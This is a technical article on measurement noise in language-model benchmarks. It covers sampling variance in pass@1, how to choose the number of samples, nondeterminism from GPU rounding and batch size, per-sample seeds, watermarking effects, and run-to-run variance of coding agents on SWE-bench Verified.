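| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.0% | 5.8 | 9.1 |

Every measured value is between about 50% and 72% of its ceiling. Squaring those ratios gives the share of one run's total variance that comes from sampling noise, which is roughly a quarter to a half. The rest comes from the choice of problems. The invented contest, with 6.0 points out of 8.8, is therefore fairly realistic.

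Abdin and colleagues also report that accuracy ranged from 30% to 70% for R1-Distill-Llama-70B and from 70% to 100% for o3-mini. Those ranges are probably too wide, because they come from smoothed curves, which extend past the highest and lowest scores. Fifty runs normally span about 4.5 standard deviations, which would be 26 points for R1-Distill-Llama-70B and 22 for o3-mini.

Their warning about small averages is better supported. They found that two averages of five runs on AIME could differ by 5 to 10 points. With a single-run standard deviation of 6 points, the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of 3.8 points, so they would differ by at least 5 points about 19% of the time and by at least 10 points slightly less than 1% of the time.

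Averaging also reduces the spread at about the rate the square-root rule predicts. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a report on a 7-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, gives standard deviations on AIME 2024 of 1.8, 1.2 and 0.7 points for averages of 16, 32 and 64 runs. Starting from 1.8, the rule predicts 1.3 and 0.9 for the larger averages. A shortfall this small is expected from rounding and from estimating a standard deviation with a limited number of repeats. Under the same rule, the three figures imply a single-run standard deviation of 5.6 to 7.2 points.

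Sun and colleagues reported individual scores for 64 runs of each R1-Distill model. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model solved between 11 and 21 per run, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved between 6 and 13. The smaller model's running average was 28.3% after 6 runs, 32.8% after 29 and 31.2% after all 64.

They measured how far smaller averages were from the 64-run average. At 32 runs, the gaps were generally close to 1 point. This method understates the error of smaller averages, because the first 32 runs are also half of the runs in the 64-run average. With a single-run standard deviation of 5.6 points, the average of the first 32 would typically differ from the 64-run average by 0.7 points, but from the true pass@1 by 1.0. At 64 runs the measured gap is always zero, while the true error is still about 0.7.

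In a second, better check, Sun and colleagues re-estimated each model's score with enough runs for a margin of ±1 point at 90% confidence, then looked at whether the earlier 64-run averages fell inside the new intervals. On AIME, three of the eight did not. Sun and colleagues concluded that the right number of runs depends on the model and the benchmark. It does, but the misses are weak evidence for this, because the 64-run averages have sampling error too. The two estimates should differ by more than 1 point about 28% of the time, or in about two of eight cases.

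*PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics problems in 18 languages, with 125 problems at each of four difficulty levels. It averaged 16 runs and reports that fluctuations between runs were mostly within 0.5 to 1.5 points. In theory, this range describes the averages more than single runs. For 125 problems and a score near 50%, the ceiling on run-to-run noise is 4.5 points. If the noise is 50% to 72% of that, as on AIME, a single run would vary by 2.2 to 3.2 points and an average of 16 by 0.6 to 0.8.

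When many scores are compared, noise alone creates a gap between the best and worst. In PolyMath, the gap between a model's best and worst language was typically around 10 points at the three harder levels. If all 18 languages had the same true accuracy and each average had a standard error of 1 point, the expected gap would be about 3.6 points. The observed gaps are much larger, so most of each gap is real. Every language has the same problems in translation, so the choice of problems doesn't affect this comparison.

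### Measured spread on science and short code

GPQA Diamond scores vary less from run to run than AIME scores because GPQA Diamond has more questions (198). Sun and colleagues calculated how many runs the four R1-Distill models need for a ±1-point margin, and those counts imply single-run standard deviations of 2.3 to 3.2 points on GPQA Diamond, compared with 5.0 to 6.5 on AIME. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's GPQA score still ranged from 34.3% to 48.0% over 64 runs, so a single run can be off by several points.

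Abdin and colleagues report lower standard deviations on GPQA, from 0.6 points for o3-mini to 2.7 for Phi-4-reasoning. These are harder to interpret because one footnote in their report gives five GPQA runs and another gives 64. A standard deviation estimated from five runs is typically off by about a third. The 0.6 for o3-mini is suspiciously low in any case. A model would vary that little if it had even odds on six questions and always got the same result on the other 192.

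There is less evidence for short programming tasks, because evaluators often publish LiveCodeBench averages without a standard deviation. Results from Liu and colleagues allow an indirect estimate. They tested one model at temperatures of 0.6, 0.85 and 1.0, with eight samples per problem at each temperature. It scored 48.8%, 48.9% and 48.5% on one set of LiveCodeBench problems, and 43.8%, 44.1% and 43.6% on a newer set. Unless a temperature effect happened to cancel the noise, an average of eight runs varies by only a few tenths of a point, so a single run varies by about a point. Six scores are little evidence, and scores would vary more for a model that solves more problems only some of the time.

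Coding agents, which work through many steps on each task, get a section of their own.

### Spreads that sampling noise can't produce

The ceiling also helps check published figures. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 seeds each and reported that pass@1 had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Independent samples on 30 problems can't have a true standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the 15 must be something else. It is probably the range from the lowest score to the highest, since the caption of the matching figure describes variation of up to 15% on AIME 2024 and 13% on AMC 2023. Twenty runs with a standard deviation of 4 points would typically span about 15 points. Their results from ten runs per model support this reading, with standard deviations on AIME 2024 of at most 8.9 points and usually between 3 and 7.

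Hochlehnert and colleagues' conclusion that one run on a small benchmark is unreliable still holds after the correction, but the size of the correction matters for planning. A tester who assumed a standard deviation of 15 points for a single run would plan for about six times as many samples as one who assumed 6 points.

Other entries exceed the ceiling by too much to be sampling noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues list a standard deviation of 6.5 points on MATH-500 for a small model that was trained with SimpleRL-Zoo and averaged 12.0%. The ceiling for that score is 1.5 points. They ran MATH-500 only three times per model, so the standard deviation is a very rough estimate, but chance alone would almost never produce an estimate of 6.5 from a true value of 1.5. Either something else changed between the runs or the entry is wrong.

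Similarly, the report by Abdin and colleagues gives o3-mini an average of 74.6% and a standard deviation of 5.1 points on Omni-MATH, a benchmark of more than 4,000 olympiad problems, where the standard deviation can be at most about 0.7 points. The same two numbers appear in the table for Phi-4-reasoning on AIME 2024, so the Omni-MATH entry is probably a copying error.

A spread above the ceiling usually means the samples in a run were not independent. If a server fails for part of one run, for example, many problems fail together, so their variances no longer add.

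### Models with the same average

Pass@1 doesn't show how a model's successes are spread over the problems. Call the model in the example A, and suppose model B has a 63.5% chance of solving each of the 30 problems. They have the same pass@1, but A reliably solves half of the problems and almost never solves a fifth of them, while B could solve or fail any problem on any attempt.

*Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2025) introduced a measure called G-Pass@k that separates such models. It is the chance that at least a fraction $\tau$ of $k$ samples solve a problem, averaged over problems. If $c$ of a problem's $n$ samples passed, the estimate for that problem is

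$$\sum_{j=\lceil \tau k\rceil}^{k}\binom{c}{j}\binom{n-c}{k-j}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The product of the two binomials in the numerator counts the groups of $k$ samples with exactly $j$ successes, and the sum includes every $j$ that meets the threshold. G-Pass@k equals pass@k when the threshold is one success and pass^k when it is all $k$, and it also allows the thresholds in between.

| Requirement, out of 16 samples | Model A | Model B |
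|---|---|---|
| at least 1 correct (pass@16) | 91% | 100% |
| at least 8 correct | 68% | 91% |
| at least 12 correct | 51% | 25% |
| all 16 correct (pass^16) | 22% | 0.07% |

B leads at the two lower thresholds, so it suits a user who can retry. A leads at the two higher ones, which makes it better for a user who needs reliability.

A single run of A has a standard error of 6.0 points and a single run of B has 8.8, so B needs slightly more than twice as many samples for an equally precise pass@1. Using the same number of samples per problem can therefore give different precision for two models with equal scores.

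### Choosing the number of samples

The choice starts from the margin of error that the tester can accept. If $s$ is the standard deviation of a single-run score and $\epsilon$ is the margin, Sun and colleagues give the number of samples per problem as

$$n\ \ge\ \left(\frac{z\,s}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

$z$ depends on the confidence level and is 1.645 for 90%. With $s$ = 6 points and a margin of ±1 point, $n$ is 98. A margin of ±2 points needs about a quarter as many, or 25.

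The tester doesn't know $s$ in advance, so Sun and colleagues suggest estimating it iteratively. The tester runs the benchmark $n_0$ times, puts the standard deviation of the scores into the formula, and stops if the result is below $n_0$. Otherwise the tester adds the missing runs and recalculates. They started with 64 runs, which is reasonable for AIME but wasteful for GPQA Diamond, which needed between 14 and 28.

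A smaller pilot works if the tester estimates $s$ from the individual problems instead of the run totals. With ten runs, the standard deviation of the totals is typically off by about 24%, and because the formula squares $s$, the recommended $n$ can easily be off by half. The counts for each problem contain more information. If a share $\hat p_i$ of the $n_0$ pilot samples solved problem $i$, then

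$$s^2\approx\frac{1}{N^2}\,\frac{n_0}{n_0-1}\sum_i \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$$

Small samples make success probabilities look more extreme than they are, and the factor $n_0/(n_0-1)$ corrects for this. A problem with no successes in the pilot adds nothing to the sum even if the model could occasionally solve it, but the correction makes up for this on average.

The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a margin and a confidence level before seeing any scores.
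2. Draw 8 to 16 samples per problem and estimate $s$ from the counts.
3. Put $s$ into the formula to get $n$.
4. Draw the remaining samples, keep the pilot ones, and calculate the standard error again from the full set.

The table gives starting points for 90% confidence. The values of $s$ for AIME and GPQA come from the measurements above. The LiveCodeBench row assumes 175 problems and a cautious $s$ of 3 points, which is well above the indirect estimate and below the ceiling of 3.8. The MATH-500 row assumes a model that scores about 95%.

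| Benchmark | Planned $s$ | $n$ for ±2 points | $n$ for ±1 point | DeepSeek's $n$ for R1 | Margin at DeepSeek's $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (30 problems) | 6 | 25 | 98 | 64 | ±1.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 3 | 7 | 25 | 64 | ±0.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (175 problems) | 3 | 7 | 25 | 8 | ±1.7 |
| MATH-500 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 16 | ±0.4 |

**AIME.** With one year's 30 problems, a margin of ±1 point takes about 2,900 outputs, many of them very long. Ten samples per problem give a margin of about ±3 points. It is better to spread the same 2,900 or so outputs over two years of the contest. With 60 problems, 49 samples each keep the margin at ±1 point, and the uncertainty from the choice of problems falls from about 6.4 points to 4.5.

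For **GPQA Diamond**, 25 samples per question are enough for most purposes, and rounding up to 28 lets the correct answer appear equally often in each of the four positions. DeepSeek's 64 samples make sampling noise very small, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 198 questions.

On LiveCodeBench, the usual eight samples per problem are enough for a margin of about 2 points. The tester should recalculate $n$ for each range of dates, because a range with half as many problems and the same mix of difficulty would need twice as many samples per problem for the same margin.

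These numbers count independent samples, which repeated runs with the same seed may not provide. Sun and colleagues ran R1-Distill-1.5B up to 16 times with each of 16 fixed seeds on three benchmarks. In 37 of the 48 cases, the average score never changed after the first run. A tester who fixes the seed for reproducibility should use a different seed for each sample and record every seed.

Drawing extra samples for the uncertain problems only modestly reduces the total number of outputs needed. The most efficient plan gives each problem a number of samples proportional to $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$. In the 30-problem example, each of the nine middle problems gets about 2.3 times as many samples as each of the others, and the plan reaches the same precision as equal sampling with about 15% fewer outputs. The tester then has to compute each problem's success rate and average those rates, since pooling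 all the outputs would give the middle problems too much weight. For most benchmarks, using the same $n$ for every problem is simpler and almost as good.

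## Why identical settings give different outputs

Two testers can use the same model, settings, prompt and checker and still get different text, even at a temperature of 0, where sampling involves no random choice. Pass@1 is less affected, because a score can be reproducible even when the text behind it isn't.

### Repeating the text and repeating the score

A rerun repeats an evaluation exactly if it produces the same tokens, and statistically if its score differs from the old one by no more than the expected sampling error. Pass@1 is an average of probabilities, so an evaluation needs only statistical repetition.

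Four groups have measured R1-Distill-7B on AIME 2024. One of them, Yuan, Li and colleagues (*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, 2025), tested it under 18 combinations of GPU count, batch size and number format.

| Tester | Samples per problem | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 64 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | 64 | 54.4%, then 55.8% in a rerun | 0.8 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 64 | 53.4% to 55.6% over 18 set-ups | 0.8 |
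| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 10 | 52.3% | 2.0 |

The groups' prompts and temperatures also differed somewhat, yet their scores differ by only about as much as sampling noise alone would produce. Two testers using 64 samples per problem should get scores more than 2 points apart about one time in fifteen.

Exact repetition is useful for other jobs, such as reproducing a faulty answer while debugging or confirming that an update to the inference software hasn't changed the outputs. Checking someone else's score doesn't require it if the outputs were saved, because anyone can mark them again without running the model.

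### Why temperature 0 doesn't fix the text

A greedy output can change only if the computed probabilities change. These probabilities change because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions.

Most inference software uses 16-bit numbers. In the common BF16 format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in different orders. If the program adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 1 gives 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds to 1 as well.

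A language model computes every token's score from a huge number of such sums, which the software splits among the GPU's cores. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that the cores' unpredictable finishing order, a popular explanation for changing outputs, isn't the main cause. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same result every time, and the calculation that produces a model's next token normally has no step that depends on which core finishes first.

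Identical settings give different outputs mainly because the batch size varies. A server processes requests from many users together, and its software splits the sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users cannot see or control. The same request can therefore go through slightly different arithmetic each time.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at a temperature of 0. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 different versions, and the most common version appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

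A rounding difference changes the output only when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under another set-up, the same model gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked a different word. The model was then continuing a different text, so its later probabilities would have differed even without further rounding differences.

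Long answers contain more near-ties. If rounding changed one token in every 1,000 on average, about 37% of 1,000-token answers would stay the same, but fewer than 1 in 20,000 answers of 10,000 tokens would. Reasoning models' outputs are especially hard to reproduce exactly because they tend to be long.

### How far a greedy score can move

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on scores by running four models greedily under 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types (Nvidia's A100 and L40S), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They also compared three number formats. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, and FP32 uses 32. Compared with BF16, FP16 keeps three more binary digits of precision and FP32 keeps 16 more. The table shows the standard deviation of the AIME 2024 score across the 12 set-ups, in points.

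| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 |

The "up to 9% variation in accuracy" in the paper's abstract is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst scores is larger. On the six A100 set-ups alone, greedy scores for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B ranged from 36.7% to 53.3%.

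When this model is run on AIME with sampling, its score has a standard deviation of about 6.5 points from run to run. The standard deviation of the 12 greedy scores is higher, at 9.2 points, but an estimate from 12 scores is typically off by about a fifth. So changing the GPU or batch size under greedy decoding moves the score roughly as much as rerunning the benchmark with sampling would. The scores of the two models that don't write long reasoning moved by less than one AIME problem.

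Scores varied less on larger benchmarks. On MATH-500, the standard deviations were 0.8 to 1.6 points in BF16 and at most about 0.2 in FP32. Output length varied even more than accuracy. For a typical AIME problem, the length of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's greedy answer had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across the BF16 set-ups. Researchers testing a method for shortening a model's reasoning could easily mistake such a change for an improvement.

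FP32 made the AIME scores repeat exactly, but it did not bring them closer to pass@1. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 43.3% with greedy decoding in all six FP32 set-ups on A100s, but averaged about 54% over 64 samples at temperature 0.7. This model often loops under greedy decoding, which probably explains much of the gap.

### What identical output costs

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to split every sum the same way regardless of batch size. This is hardest for attention, the operation that combines information from all the earlier tokens. For a text of 1,000 tokens, ordinary software might split the sum into four pieces of 250 in one run and a different number in another. The modified software always uses three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

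With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, ordinary vLLM finished 1,000 short requests in 26 seconds. The modified version took 55 seconds at first and 42 after optimisation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang, another popular program for running open models.

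This fix doesn't guarantee the same output on a different type of GPU or a different software version, because either can change the arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues' remedy, switching to the higher-precision FP32 format, does help across machines because it makes rounding differences so small that they rarely change a token. On MATH-500, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's greedy answers differed between set-ups on 99.6% of problems in BF16 and on 5.8% in FP32 (the paper's main text gives 2.2% for FP32).

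FP32 doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, described in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS). It stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one at a time, just before each multiplication. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32 and was about as stable, with identical AIME scores across six set-ups. The arithmetic is still 32-bit, so it probably saves little time.

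For a pass@1 score, extra computing time is better used to draw more samples than to make outputs exactly repeatable, which does not reduce the standard error. The optimised repeatable version from Thinking Machines Lab took 1.6 times as long as ordinary vLLM. In that time, ordinary vLLM could draw 60% more samples, which would cut the standard error by about a fifth.

For a tester who has to report a single greedy run, however, Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32, which at least stops the score from depending on the batch size. The trade-off also changes in reinforcement learning, where a trainer needs the probabilities computed in training to match the ones used in sampling. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, training collapsed partway through when the probabilities didn't match and nobody corrected for it, but ran smoothly when they were identical.

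### One seed per sample

To sample a token, the program lays the tokens' probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, draws a random number in that range, and picks the token whose interval contains it. A fixed seed makes the program draw the same random numbers in each run. A rounding difference shifts the interval boundaries slightly, but it changes the pick only when the random number falls very close to one of them.

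A tester who fixes the seed and runs the benchmark 16 times may therefore get nearly the same sample each time. This usually happened with the smallest R1-Distill model in Sun and colleagues' fixed-seed experiment. Among the three larger models, which they ran the same way, the 7-billion-parameter model's averages always stopped changing by the second run, but the 14-billion-parameter model's mostly kept shifting slightly until the last run.

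On AIME 2024, the averages for different seeds were far apart. They would have been close together if the 16 runs had been independent. The fourth column below comes from the single-run standard deviations implied by Sun and colleagues' sample counts.

| R1-Distill model | Lowest and highest average over 16 seeds | Standard deviation between seeds | Expected from 16 independent samples | Independent samples that 16 runs are worth |
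|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 18.3% and 36.7% | 4.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 7B | 41.7% and 65.0% | 5.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 14B | 58.1% and 76.2% | 4.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 32B | 66.7% and 75.0% | 2.4 | 1.3 | 4.8 |

The last column is approximate, since an estimate from 16 seeds can easily be off by a third. For the three smaller models, though, 16 runs with one seed gave little more information than a single run. The 14B model's averages kept changing slightly from run to run, but most of each score still came from the seed, so small changes in the average don't show that runs are independent.

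The general rule is that $n$ samples with a correlation of $r$ between any two of them are worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

independent samples. With $r=1$, this is 1 for any $n$. Even at $r=0.2$, 16 samples are worth only 4.

A single seed can also reverse a ranking by chance. With seed 7716, the 7B model averaged 65.0% and the 14B model 62.7%, although the 14B model scored about 14 points higher over all 16 seeds.

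A simple scheme for giving every sample its own seed is

$$\text{seed}=1000\times\text{problem number}+\text{sample number}$$

so the twelfth sample for problem 7 has seed 7012. This works for up to 999 samples per problem, and publishing the rule is enough to record every seed. It also avoids starting every problem in a run with the same random numbers, which could make results on different problems rise and fall together.

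Leaving the seed blank doesn't always produce new random draws. Sun and colleagues left it blank in their main experiments, where vLLM was supposed to pick a new seed each time. When they reran AIME 2024, 18 of the 20 models got the same score to one decimal place, which suggests that the rerun repeated many of the same draws.

The 64 runs within each evaluation differed, so each average is still a reasonable estimate of pass@1. But the gap between the two evaluations understates the noise. Sun and colleagues call this gap the "baseline fluctuation" and use it to judge other effects.

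A tester can detect this error by counting the distinct outputs for each problem. At ordinary temperatures, two independent reasoning samples of several thousand tokens should almost never be identical.

### What hosted interfaces promise

Many providers don't accept a seed, but OpenAI has accepted one since 2023 on a "best effort" basis. OpenAI says in its documentation that outputs will "mostly be identical" if the seed, the other parameters and a value called the system fingerprint all match. The fingerprint identifies the configuration of the servers behind the model, and OpenAI warns that it may change a few times a year.

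Microsoft, which sells the same models through its Azure cloud, makes a weaker promise. It describes the seed as a preview feature in its documentation and says that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and the fingerprint match. It also says that requests with a larger token limit are generally less repeatable. This fits the arithmetic above, because a longer answer has more tokens that rounding could change.

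OpenAI's support for seeds has also been shrinking. Developers on its forum reported in 2025 that the seed works for GPT-4.1 only through the older Chat Completions interface and that the newer Responses interface doesn't support it. In October 2025, another developer noted that the Chat Completions seed was labeled "deprecated", which usually means a company plans to remove a feature.

Running without a seed does little harm to a pass@1 evaluation, because separate requests should still give separate samples. The tester can't regenerate a particular output without the seed, but can save every output instead. The fingerprint is worth recording wherever an interface returns it. If it changes during an evaluation, the outputs before and after the change came from different configurations, and the tester can compare their scores.

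### Whether hardware changes the average score

Rounding can change the text of every answer without changing pass@1. The average changes only if the new answers are correct more or less often than the old ones. Some published differences between machines look large enough to suggest that rounding does affect how often answers are correct.

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters with different GPUs and memory. On AIME 2024, scores varied by up to 8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenRS model and by 6 points for R1-Distill-7B. The researchers concluded that hardware affects accuracy even after averaging over several seeds.

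Their standard procedure of averaging over ten runs leaves a lot of noise on 30 problems. R1-Distill-7B had a single-run standard deviation of 6.3 points in their tests, so an average of ten runs has a standard error of 2.0. The highest and lowest of five such averages from identical clusters would typically differ by about 4.6 points, and by 6 or more about a fifth of the time. The 6-point gap is therefore weak evidence of any hardware effect.

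The 8-point gap is harder to dismiss as noise. The three OpenRS models have single-run standard deviations of 4.6, 6.0 and 7.7 points. Noise alone would produce a gap of 8 points or more about 0.1%, 2% or 14% of the time, depending on which model it was. But 8 points is the largest gap among several models and benchmarks, which makes it more likely that luck contributed.

The experiments with 64 samples per problem are a better test, and they show almost no hardware effect. Yuan and colleagues' 18 averages for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B span 2.2 points, less than the roughly 2.9 that sampling noise alone would typically produce.

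Sun and colleagues compared running a model on one GPU with splitting it across two, a technique called tensor parallelism. They summarise the differences as less than 2 points, though their full results include one of 2.2. For the 16 models they tested this way, the average difference was 0.8 points on the two AIME contests and 0.4 on GPQA Diamond. Two independent averages of 64 runs would differ by about that much even with the same GPU setup. Sun and colleagues point out that two-thirds of the differences were larger than their baseline fluctuation, but that baseline is too small.

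Yuan and colleagues argue that low precision also adds variance to sampled scores, so testers who use BF16 may need more runs. Their AIME results don't support this. With 64 samples, the standard deviation across set-ups for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was 0.4 points in BF16 and 0.7 in FP32, and sampling noise alone would give about 0.8.

On MATH-500 with four samples per problem, the same model's scores varied more in BF16 (0.3 points) than in FP32 (0.1). Four independent samples should produce a variation of about 0.3, so the FP32 variation is surprisingly small. This is probably because every set-up used the same seeds and reproduced much of the same text in FP32. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored exactly 11.25% on AIME in all six set-ups in FP32. Those six scores give only as much information as one evaluation with 64 samples, and their agreement does not show how far 11.25%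 is from the true pass@1.

### Different providers and unannounced changes

Several companies may sell access to the same open model, each using its own GPUs, batch sizes and software. The results above suggest that their average scores should be very close if they all run the same weights in the same format.

A provider can also change the model's success probabilities. It might compress the weights to fewer bits to save money, use a different chat template or impose a shorter token limit. A tester can look for such changes by running GPQA Diamond through two providers with 25 samples per question each. If the single-run standard deviation is about 3 points, a gap of more than 1.7 points between the two average scores would be unlikely to come from sampling noise. A service that passes requests to several providers may mix their outputs in one evaluation, so it is safest to use a single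 provider and name it when reporting the score.

Companies can also change how they run a model without changing its name. OpenAI's fingerprint is meant to reveal changes in its servers' numerical configuration, but other changes appear only in documentation. On November 3, 2026, Anthropic announced that text from Claude Opus 4.7, which it had released in April, now carries its watermark. Logs show the same model name for samples from before and after this change, although their tokens were picked by different procedures.

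### How a watermark picks tokens

According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the watermark uses a secret key and the few preceding words, instead of a random number generator, to choose between plausible tokens. Anyone with the key can then check whether a text follows the resulting pattern. Anthropic compares this to playing a board game with the digits of pi in place of dice. The moves still look random to the players, but someone who knows the digits can recognise the sequence afterwards.

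The watermark can't influence the choice of token when only one is right, as in the answer to 2 + 2, so code generally contains less of the watermark than ordinary prose. Anthropic reports that its internal tests found no effect on the content or readability of Claude's text. Anthropic's method is a version of Google DeepMind's, and Google found no significant difference in users' ratings when it watermarked part of Gemini's traffic. These results suggest that the effect on pass@1 is small, though neither company's test measured benchmark accuracy.

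Google DeepMind's *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024) describes the method's guarantee as applying to a single sequence, meaning that one watermarked output has the same distribution as an ordinary one. This doesn't imply that 64 outputs for the same problem are independent. If the key and the recent words fully determined every choice, all 64 would be identical. If they only partly determine the choices, the outputs could be correlated, and the formula for correlated samples would apply.

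Anthropic's article doesn't discuss this case. A tester can check roughly by counting the distinct outputs for each problem and looking at how early they diverge. If outputs were identical, or shared long openings far more often than those of an unwatermarked model, the calculated standard error would be too small.

Users cannot turn off the watermark on most current Claude models. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, whose text may not reliably carry the mark if the user changes temperature, top-p or top-k. The newer models it covers have no such exception.

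## Repeated runs of coding agents

On a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, one attempt is a long series of model outputs and tool calls. The model writes reasoning and a command, such as a search through the project's files. The scaffold runs the command and adds its output to the text the model reads next. This continues until the agent submits a change to the code or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

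Each model output in an agent's run adds sampling noise, and the tools add more randomness. A download can be slow, a test can run out of memory, or a busy model server can delay the agent past its time limit.

### How one token changes an attempt

Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B twice at a temperature of 0 on a task from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The task asks for a way to loop directly over the pages of Django's `Paginator` class. The first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical. One run then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

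In the first run, the agent searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax, so the run failed. In the second, the agent searched a whole directory, read more of the code and put the method in the right place, so the run passed. The tiny rounding differences that change greedy outputs are enough to make two runs diverge like this.

Repeated runs usually diverge very early, and greedy decoding (a temperature of 0) delays this but doesn't prevent it. For DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding tasks, the median first difference between two runs came at the 5th token at a temperature of 1.0 and at the 56th at a temperature of 0. For Qwen3-32B, it came at the 9th token at 1.0 and the 32nd at 0.

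Runs that diverge early often reach the same result. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. GPT-6 Astra cleaned up a spreadsheet column of movie titles in all five of its attempts, but took between two and seven batches of actions. The longest attempt entered separate formulas for successive rows, while the shortest filled the whole column with a single formula.

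Bjarnason and colleagues expect scores to vary more as tasks get longer. For pass@1, this is true only if longer tasks lead to more problems that the agent solves on some attempts but not others, because each attempt still either passes or fails.

### Sixty thousand attempts on SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (which its developers trained further from Qwen3-32B) and Devstral-2, a 123-billion-parameter coding model. They ran each model in two scaffolds, at its recommended temperature and at temperature 0. One scaffold, nano-agent, is a minimal program they wrote that allows 500 tool calls per attempt. The other, R2E-Gym, allows 100, and DeepSWE-preview's developers had used it in training. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts and 1.88 million tool calls, or about 31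 per attempt.

The table gives the average score over ten runs and the standard deviation between runs.

| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 23.9% ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4% ± 1.2 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 34.9% ± 1.5 |
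| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8% ± 1.6 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored from 19.8% to 25.2% at a temperature of 0. Ten runs typically span about three standard deviations, so these gaps are expected from the table, and more runs would have produced wider ones. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, single runs of two identical agents would differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time, so confirming a gain of that size takes several runs of each agent.

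Setting the temperature to 0 didn't make the scores steadier. In all six comparisons, the standard deviation at 0 was at least as high as at the recommended temperature. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter, so this doesn't prove that agents are noisier at 0.

The scaffold affected scores far more than noise did. Devstral-2 scored 28.6 points lower in R2E-Gym than in nano-agent, though the study doesn't isolate the cause. The size of the effect varies by model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised coding benchmark of 642 tasks, reports scores for three models in three scaffolds each. One model's scores differed by 7.5 points between its best and worst scaffolds, while another's differed by only 0.9, which noise could explain. A coding-agent score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold.

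### Temperature in agents

DeepSWE-preview scored 11.0 points lower in nano-agent and 15.2 points lower in R2E-Gym at temperature 0 than at 1.0. The averages have standard errors of about half a point or less, so chance can't explain either drop. Devstral-2's scores at 0.2 and 0 were within half a point of each other, a difference chance could easily explain.

Testing every model at temperature 0 would also have wrongly suggested that DeepSWE-preview's training made it worse. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview beat Qwen3-32B, the model it was trained from, by 10.5 points at their recommended temperatures. At temperature 0, it scored 3.1 points lower.

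Bjarnason and colleagues attribute DeepSWE-preview's gain to random exploration, though they didn't test this. Another possible reason is that greedy agents sometimes fail to hand in an answer. *Scrouting* (2026) describes a small agent that searches a code repository for the files relevant to a task. On 450 test tasks, it found the right files at a rate of 0.11 with greedy decoding and 0.31 with one sample at a temperature of 0.9. The rate is the product of two numbers:

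| | Greedy | Temperature 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks on which the agent gave an answer | 0.213 | 0.718 |
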